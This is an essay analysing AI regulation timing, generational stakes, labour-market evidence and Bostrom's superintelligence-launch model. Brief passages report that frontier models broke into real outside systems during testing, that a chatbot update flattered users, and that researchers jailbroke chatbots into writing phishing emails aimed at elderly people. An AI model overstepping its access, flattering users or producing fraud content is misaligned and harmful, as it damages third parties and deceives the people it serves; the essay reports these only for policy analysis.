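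### Discretion and the time it bought

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to how the government used its power. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) argues that companies are still formally free to release their models, but that this freedom now depends on "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power". A company that doesn't know the standard can't plan to meet it and has little basis for challenging a refusal.

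Ball made much the same complaint in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. The law limits the reasons the Food and Drug Administration can give for rejecting a drug, and the agency has to explain its decision in writing and allow appeals. Anthropic had none of these protections. Officials who had little time or technical background, and who already distrusted the company, had to judge how serious the flaw in Fable was. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so outsiders could not tell whether the June order was about safety or a grudge. Ball wanted Congress to pass a law restraining both the industry and the government.

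A supporter of the order can reply that Congress had passed no such law, so the government had to use the powers it already had. Attackers can start using a model on the day of its release, while hospitals and banks need weeks to repair their software. On this view, a crude restriction that officials could lift 18 days later did little lasting harm and gave such organizations time to make repairs.

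The value of that time depends on what people did with it. For most of the 18 days, American security firms couldn't use Mythos either, and officials restored access for only a small group of them in late June. The 2 June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but the deadline for setting it up was 2 July, by which time the restriction had ended. If Anthropic was right about rival models, attackers had other tools throughout. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June is a better example of gaining time, since chosen partners could work with the model before the public could.

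### The incidents during testing

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents and concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions.

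These incidents happened at a stage that most existing rules barely covered. The June order gave the government a chance to examine a model shortly before a company shared it with partners. The AI Act may exempt the tests as research, and IFP found that the state transparency laws did not cover OpenAI's incident. Both the legislators who acted early and the officials who improvised had focused on models about to reach customers.

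### What Congress did with the warning

Congress moved quickly at first. On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) records. The 269-page draft it came from had appeared seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

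The original bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains. The earlier draft would have limited the states even more. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its limits on the states.

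Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that there was essentially no chance of action before the November elections. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's general explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Four companies had by then reported break-ins by their own models, but this evidently wasn't enough to make Congress act.

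The White House turned to voluntary promises instead. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord leaves open whether these steps will later become law. The companies were already taking some of them or had promised to.

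In December the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the plan does respond to the summer's incidents. But the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, whereas SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory a year earlier.

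The three bills before Congress in December are better targeted than those of 2024, which is the benefit Ball expected from waiting. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use and let officials insist on meaningful human oversight of automated research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, which is roughly what happened in the summer. Under the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a striking change from the summer.

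None of this is binding yet. When the current Congress ends in early January, any bills it hasn't passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the new version. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as early as June 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until December 2028, more than two and a half years after Mythos.

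### Ball's three conditions against the record

Ball argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation* that waiting would end in disaster only if three conditions all held.

| Condition | What had happened by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Models leap to being able to cause catastrophic harm | Mythos could exploit flaws in every major operating system, but nobody has tied $500 million in damage to it | Partly |
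| Nobody adequately controls those models | Anthropic restricted Mythos by choice, but four companies' models broke into outside systems during tests | Partly |
| Policymakers stay indifferent for 6 to 18 months | The White House acted in about two months, while Congress passed nothing in eight | No |

Ball was right that officials would react once they saw strong evidence, and no catastrophe has happened. These two facts are the best evidence so far in favor of waiting.

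However, the government's reaction doesn't explain why Mythos did so little damage, because for about nine weeks after the announcement the main protection was Anthropic's own caution. A less careful company could have released a similar model, and officials would have responded only after attackers had it. So far, strong evidence has led to an unpublished letter and a voluntary accord rather than the well-designed federal law Ball hoped for, though Congress still has time to pass one within the 18 months he allowed.

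### How little two cases can prove

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either side. If the chance of one were 5% a year, two years would still pass without one about 90% of the time, so someone who believed in a 5% risk should hardly change their mind after such a period.

The EU and the United States are also not independent experiments. The same few companies sell to both, and most are American, so European safety depends heavily on what happens in California and Washington. Many of the same people shaped both sets of rules. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned. CSIS concludes that the two sets of rules developed together. It traces the computing threshold in most American bills to a 2023 order by President Biden, which EU negotiators also used as a reference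 point.

The EU's amendment shows that legislators can revise an early AI law in time, and the June orders show that governments can act within weeks. But these two cases can't show how often either would happen again, or whether an American statute in 2024 would have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

### The social media precedent

Campaigners for early rules cite social media more than any other precedent. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023, and Britain's main child-safety duties started in July 2025, almost 19 years after Facebook opened. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Rules on AI have come much faster. The EU's duties for general-purpose models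 and California's SB 53 both arrived within three years of ChatGPT's release.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm the delay did. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared student surveys from colleges that had just got Facebook with surveys from colleges still waiting. Students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as people's does when they lose a job. By contrast, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changed adolescents' health across the population.

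Legislators who demanded proof would therefore still be waiting, which supports the complaint that demanding proof can block action indefinitely. The same uncertainty makes it hard to call the delay a disaster. The precedent offers stronger support for requiring companies to disclose their research. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research that linked Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls. If a law had required the company to publish such findings, they could have informed the debate earlier.

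American legislators also passed some laws early. In 1996, before social media existed, Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998 it passed a children's privacy law that required parental consent to collect data from children under 13. Platforms responded by setting their minimum age at 13 and mostly took users' word for it. Both laws shaped the industry for decades and proved very hard to change, which Ball fears will also happen with AI laws. The case shows that passing a badly chosen law early can be dangerous, as can having no law.

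The comparison doesn't cover harm that can't be undone. Social media harmed people gradually and through mass use, and governments could still change course, as Australia did in December 2025 when it barred under-16s from having accounts. After a theft of model weights or a catastrophe, governments might be unable to undo the damage. If AI can do that kind of harm, delay is more dangerous than the history of social media suggests.

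A society can change course too late to help some of its members. Someone who joined Facebook at 13 on the day it opened to the public was 31 when Britain's child-safety duties took effect.

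## Whether the harms fall mostly on people who are young today

Supporters of the generational argument assume that people who are young today will bear most of the harm AI does. This depends on when the harm comes, since older people have fewer years left. Using official American death rates, *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates that a 20-year-old can expect to live another 59.7 years on average, and a 75-year-old another 12.5.

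People aged 20 and 75 in 2028 would lose roughly that many years in a catastrophe that year. A catastrophe in 2060 would affect hardly any of today's 75-year-olds, since only 3% of them will live to 100, which they would reach in 2051. About 93% of today's 20-year-olds would be alive in 2060, at age 54.

The same death rates give figures for other ages and dates. In the average years lost below, anyone who had already died of something else counts as losing zero years.

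| Age in 2026 | Still alive in 2031 | Average years lost in a 2031 catastrophe | Still alive in 2051 | Average years lost in a 2051 catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Over 99% | 55 | 96% | 35 |
| 40 | 99% | 36 | 87% | 17 |
| 60 | 95% | 19 | 49% | 3 |
| 75 | 84% | 8 | 3% | Less than 0.1 |

If the catastrophe comes in 2031, someone who is 20 today loses, on average, about seven times as many years of life as someone who is 75 today. If it comes in 2051, the ratio is about 500 to one. The same averages apply to a lasting harm that kills nobody, such as a permanent dictatorship, because they are also the years each group could expect to live under it.

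Most of the people who will decide on AI rules are between these extremes. A 65-year-old, about the age of the median US senator, has a 93% chance of being alive in 2031 and a 31% chance in 2051. Forty-year-olds have a large stake whether the harms arrive in 2031 or 2051.

Arias and colleagues call their table a snapshot because it assumes that 2024 death rates never change. If AI led to better medicine, today's older people would live longer and share more of the later consequences. Life expectancy also differs widely between groups. At age 20, Asian Americans can expect to live another 66.3 years, and American Indians and Alaska Natives another 52.5. That gap is longer than the remaining life expectancy of a 75-year-old, so anyone who ranks people's claims by how long they can expect to live would have to rank these groups too.

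### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of when AI will reach the abilities people fear differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures forecasters are at the early end. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

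Their main evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. They calculate that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known.

A larger panel expects a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75%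 chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Allowing for the possibility that AGI doesn't come this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The two groups were partly predicting different things, since AI could take over AI research before it is good at every office job. But the AI Futures forecasters also expect AI to surpass experts at almost everything very soon, so the different definitions explain only some of the gap between their forecasts.

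Both forecasts are open to doubt. The panel answered before the summer's break-ins and METR's November estimate, and it may have been too cautious even then. It expected the best model by the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person between three and four hours. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Mythos before the survey closed.

Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their dates also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months, and future updates could make it later again.

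Neither group was forecasting a catastrophe, which might come years after the technology or never. But the sooner dangerous AI arrives, the weaker the claim that older people will escape its harms. If it arrives in 2027 and does its damage by 2031, about 84% of today's 75-year-olds and nearly all of today's legislators will still be alive. If it arrives around 2050, most of today's senators will escape the harms, but governments will have more time to prepare.

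### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

Some harms may already have begun, and these can be studied without a forecast. The best-known evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which updates a study they first published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to follow one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help automate, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

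Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

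Employers did this mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large falls in employment for young software developers and customer service staff, and growth for young home health aides, whose physical work AI can't easily do. The falls were also concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude, people hand whole tasks to AI. The economists found no similar pattern where people mostly work alongside AI. They suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable.

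They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap remained when they left out technology firms, or allowed for higher interest rates or remote work. Education is harder to rule out as a cause, because the jobs most exposed to AI tend to need degrees. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs fell from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI hurts graduates in particular, in which case the comparison understates AI's effect.

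The pandemic complicates the timing too. Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs in 2020, and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the 2020 gain, leaving about 17 to explain. In an earlier update, in February 2026, the economists found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 when they used the fullest set of controls. They thought the earlier falls probably had other causes.

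ADP's customers may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points at ADP's firms, but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists' August 2026 summary of the work, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more than they used to on how the calculation is set up.

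Government payroll records give some independent support. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, with each state's industries counted separately, over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Hiring fell almost immediately, which casts doubt on AI as the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Tucker also found that unexpected interest-rate changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

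### Studies that found little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for jobs. If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, a rise should have been visible then. They used the federal government's monthly household survey to compare these graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, although this made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher.

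This conflicts with the payroll evidence less than it seems to. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop is employed, but not in a job exposed to AI. The household survey also includes fairly few people of any given age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect. Together, the studies suggest that young people are getting fewer of the jobs AI can do, but not that their unemployment has risen much.

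Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) describes research by the Budget Lab at Yale that found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Stanford economists agree that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample, so their employment could fall sharply without changing the total much. The Dallas Fed calculated that the fall in their employment would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall unemployment rate.

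The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* describes a Danish study in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched the answers to government records. They found that adopting AI had no effect on earnings or hours. The survey covered people who already had jobs, so the result is less informative about people who were not hired.

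A poor start to a career could matter for decades, or only for a few years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who left college during recessions earned about 9% less at first, but that the loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. Much of the recovery came from moving to better employers. If AI permanently removed the junior jobs in which people learn a profession, graduates might have no better employers to move to, and the recession evidence would understate the harm.

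### Older workers and victims of fraud

Older workers have kept their jobs so far, but those who lose one could have more trouble than younger workers finding another. David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button sent more than 40,000 fictional job applications to American employers for *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019). For administrative jobs, women aged about 65 received 47% fewer replies than equally qualified women of about 30. Office jobs are among the most exposed to AI. If employers move from hiring fewer trainees to dismissing experienced clerks, a 60-year-old may never find another job, while a 23-year-old has more working years to lose but still has time to retrain.

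Fraud is a clearer case of a harm that costs older people more. Americans over 60 reported losing almost $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, more than any other age group, according to the FBI. The Federal Trade Commission has found that people in their twenties report losing money to fraud more often than people in their seventies, but that older victims typically lose more each time. Neither agency's figures show how much of this fraud depended on AI.

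One experiment suggests how AI could worsen fraud against older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen got chatbots to write deceptive emails and sent them to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom fell for them. The researchers didn't test younger people in the same way, so the result shows that AI can deceive older people but not that it deceives them more easily than younger people.

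### Children and chatbots

Many teenagers use chatbots for company. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend or a fictional character, and that about half used one regularly. Roughly a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot said or did.

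The most serious claims come from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbot drew him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused her son's death.

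These cases could show that a chatbot responded terribly to a child in danger, but not how often this happens or whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides. Young people who are already lonely or depressed may also talk to chatbots more, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they caused no harm.

The best experiments have the same problem. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people, all adults, to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbots most ended the study lonelier and more dependent on them. But participants chose how long to talk, so the researchers could not tell whether heavy use had made them lonelier.

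In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that about 13% had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those said the advice was helpful. People can feel helped without their health improving, and a survey can't include the teenagers who suffered the worst harm. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that banning children from chatbots would benefit all of them.

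Adults can be vulnerable too, but there are good reasons to protect children more. They have less experience of manipulation, and many companies design products that children use without a parent present. This argument depends on what children are like now, not on how long they will live, so it doesn't extend to a 24-year-old looking for work.

### What young people gain

Young people also have more years to benefit from AI, and school is one of the first places where they might. Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. In Nigeria, a World Bank team offered randomly chosen secondary-school students a six-week after-school course to practise English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short course. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

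Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found less encouraging results in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a study of nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than students without one, but then scored 17% lower than those students on an exam where nobody had a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely removed the harm to exam scores, but it didn't raise them above the scores of students who had practised without a chatbot.

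Both trials used models that are now old, and better ones could teach better or make it easier to avoid learning. Product design and the teacher's role seem to matter at least as much as whether students have access to AI. The same child might gain from an AI tutor at school and later struggle to find a first job, and nobody has compared the combined benefits and harms across age groups.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But 68% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If both predictions are right, today's young people will probably experience much of both the benefit and that harm.

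### Which harms frontier rules could prevent

Rules on how companies develop frontier models could prevent some of these harms, but others need different laws.

| Harm | Who bears more of it | Could rules on frontier development help? | Other laws that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills people of every age | Young people lose the most years | Yes, if tests or limits stop the dangerous model | Disease surveillance, computer security |
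| Fewer entry-level jobs | Workers in their early twenties | Mainly by slowing AI down | Support for training and first jobs |
| Experienced workers who can't find a new job | People near retirement | Mainly by slowing AI down | Retraining, laws against age discrimination |
| Chatbots that harm their users | Children and vulnerable adults | Partly, if tests cover this harm | Age checks, design rules, liability |
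| Fraud | Older people lose the most money | A little, since criminals can use open models | Duties on banks and phone companies |

Job losses are a weak reason for rules on frontier models. A model that does a trainee's work well is working as its developer intended, so it could pass every safety test and still replace the trainee. Requiring approval before release would help only by delaying the model. Even if companies never train another model, employers can keep replacing junior staff as they learn to use existing ones. Lawmakers who want to protect first jobs could instead pay employers to train young people, or change taxes that make software cheaper than staff.

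Chatbots are a harder case, because some of their dangers come from training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had given too much weight to users' approval when it trained the model. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because other tests and early users' reactions looked good.

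A law on AI development could have required OpenAI to test for this behaviour and act on the results. California's SB 53 would not have done so even if it had been in force, because it concerns catastrophic risks. Legislators who want rules on frontier AI to protect children would have to add emotional manipulation to what companies must test for, and find tests that predict how a 14-year-old will respond after months of conversation.

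## Whether younger people gain from slower AI development

Slower development would postpone AI's benefits as well as its harms, and some people would die before the benefits arrived. Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence gives the fullest treatment of how this trade-off varies with age. He compares the launch to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that cause most of these deaths.

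He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today. That suits a comparison between today's 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, but it leaves out everyone who might be born later.

### How much risk is worth taking

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when:

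(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

Putting other numbers in place of the 40 gives the highest risk worth taking at different ages:

| What success brings | Average person (40 years left) | 20-year-old (60 years left) | 75-year-old (12 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,400-year life | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| 20 extra years | 33% | 25% | 63% |
| 20 extra years, with every year after launch twice as good | 67% | 63% | 81% |

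If advanced AI succeeds in giving people 1,400 years of life, age hardly matters because everyone has far more to gain than to lose. Age matters a great deal if the gain is modest, because a 20-year-old would risk 60 remaining years to gain another 20, while a 75-year-old would risk only 12.

Few people of any age would accept a 96% chance of death. Bostrom points out that most would refuse even a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. In more elaborate versions of the model, he therefore makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before, which makes the optimal delay longer.

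### When another year's delay pays

People can also launch later, after researchers have made AI safer. To benefit, a person then has to survive until the launch, and the launch has to succeed. Call the risk of catastrophe p, the person's chance of dying in the coming year m, and the amount by which a year of safety research would reduce the risk d. Launching now gives the person a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting a year gives them a (1 − m) × (1 − p + d) chance, which is higher, to a close approximation, when:

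d > m × (1 − p)

Another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the yearly chance of dying multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. This ignores the value of the year spent waiting, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years. Including it lowers the required fall in risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from launching advanced AI is 20%. About 5% of Americans aged 80 die within a year, so an 80-year-old gains from waiting only if the risk falls by about four percentage points a year. A 20-year-old is so unlikely to die within a year that the required fall is less than 0.06 points, and once the value of the extra year is counted, no fall is required. If a year of research would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, the 20-year-old should want to wait and the 80-year-old should want to launch.

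The gap is just as wide over longer periods. With recent American death rates, and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best waits are roughly these:

| Age now | Best wait | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 years | 2% |
| 40 | 14 years | 5% |
| 60 | 5 years | 12% |
| 80 | None | 20% |

Bostrom agrees that young and healthy people can tolerate longer delays, but he doesn't calculate the delays by age. His main model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, a rate Americans don't reach until their early seventies. At that rate, the best delay in this example is only about eight months.

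Using a single death rate also makes a short delay look deadlier than it would be. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population each year, which is less than a third of the rate in his model. With the true rate, which would rise slowly as today's population aged, the best wait in this example would be several years. Even if only people alive today count, the case for hurrying is weaker than his formula implies.

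The best wait also depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of almost nine years and a launch when the risk is 32%. The wait would be shorter if progress were much faster, because the work would soon be done, or much slower, because people would gain little by waiting.

Young people age, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to follow their preferences. Someone who turned 20 at the end of that 23-year wait would, by the same calculation, want to wait about ten more years. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group could find its own reasons to postpone the launch.

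### Slowing down early or late

Bostrom prefers a brief pause late in development because he expects safety research to progress fastest once AGI exists. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply to AGI. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use its help. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than companies otherwise would and use some of the time saved for a pause of months or a few years.

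A young person who accepts this reasoning might oppose slowing research today but still want a long pause later. But that plan depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment, when competition would be fiercest, so young people also have a reason to want governments to prepare early.

Medical advances made without superintelligence could also reduce the conflict between older and younger people. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that such advances will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, so older people could be nearly as patient as the young.

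### Whose claim counts for more

Adding up everyone's years of life counts each year equally, whoever gets it. Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people have the least to lose if the launch fails and can't wait for better odds. He adds that people in poor countries, although younger on average, have fewer years left than people in rich ones.

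This conclusion depends on how people's lifespans affect how well off they are. Bostrom considers four possibilities:

| Someone is better off if they | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Have more years left | Old and sick people | Earlier |
| Have already lived longer | Young people | Pulled later |
| Will live longer in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier |
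| Reach about 70, after which extra years add little | Young people | Much later |

To judge who is worse off, Bostrom prefers to count the total years a person lives, and he rejects counting only the years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom thinks their claims to the medicine are about equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger. If medicine keeps improving, today's children in rich countries will live longer than people who are now about 80, so the older group counts as worse off.

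Bostrom calls the last possibility the "full cup" view, because a life holds only so much and pouring in more adds nothing. It nearly reverses his results. On this view, a 20-year-old American can expect about 47 worthwhile years before 70 without superintelligence and about 49 with it. The highest risk worth taking for that person falls from 96% to about 4%. People over 70 have little to gain or lose, so younger people's interests count most. But if success also made every year twice as good, the 20-year-old's limit would rise to about 52%.

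The "fair innings" view in medical ethics also favours people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. It holds that people who die young are denied their fair share of life, so they should come first when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would grow too, whereas on the "full cup" view a life would still be complete at 70. Most healthy 20-year-olds will reach 70 without superintelligence, so on the fair innings view they have good reason to refuse to gamble those years. A 20-year-old with a fatal illness has the strongest claim to a quick launch. The view therefore favours people who are likely to die young, rather than everyone who is young now.

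Bostrom replies that people undervalue long lives because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is a good answer to the full-cup view, since these patients clearly valued their extra years. It is a weaker answer to the fairness argument, because a 75-year-old who wants more life as much as anyone has still had decades that a 20-year-old has not.

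People also care about one another, so grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom thinks these feelings roughly cancel out.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström first objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future people out of his new paper. Bostrom became known partly for arguing that human extinction would be terrible because of all the lives it would prevent. The paper leaves that perspective for later work, and Häggström fears that policymakers will use the results before that work is done. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first.

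Bostrom has told other critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers often work out the implications of one view at a time. He also argues that voters and governments care much more about their living fellow citizens than about people in the distant future. Critics answer that governments plan many decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

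Even a little concern for future people can lengthen the wait. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, people who cared only about themselves would wait about nine years. If they would give up a tenth of their own expected years to protect future generations, they could wait about 22 years. The risk at launch would then be about 16%, half what it would be after nine years.

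Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without asking what they want. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Overriding such a refusal on the basis of a calculation would be paternalistic. He wants consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone launches superintelligence. This would give more say to young people, who outnumber the old in much of the world, but it would be very hard to organise.

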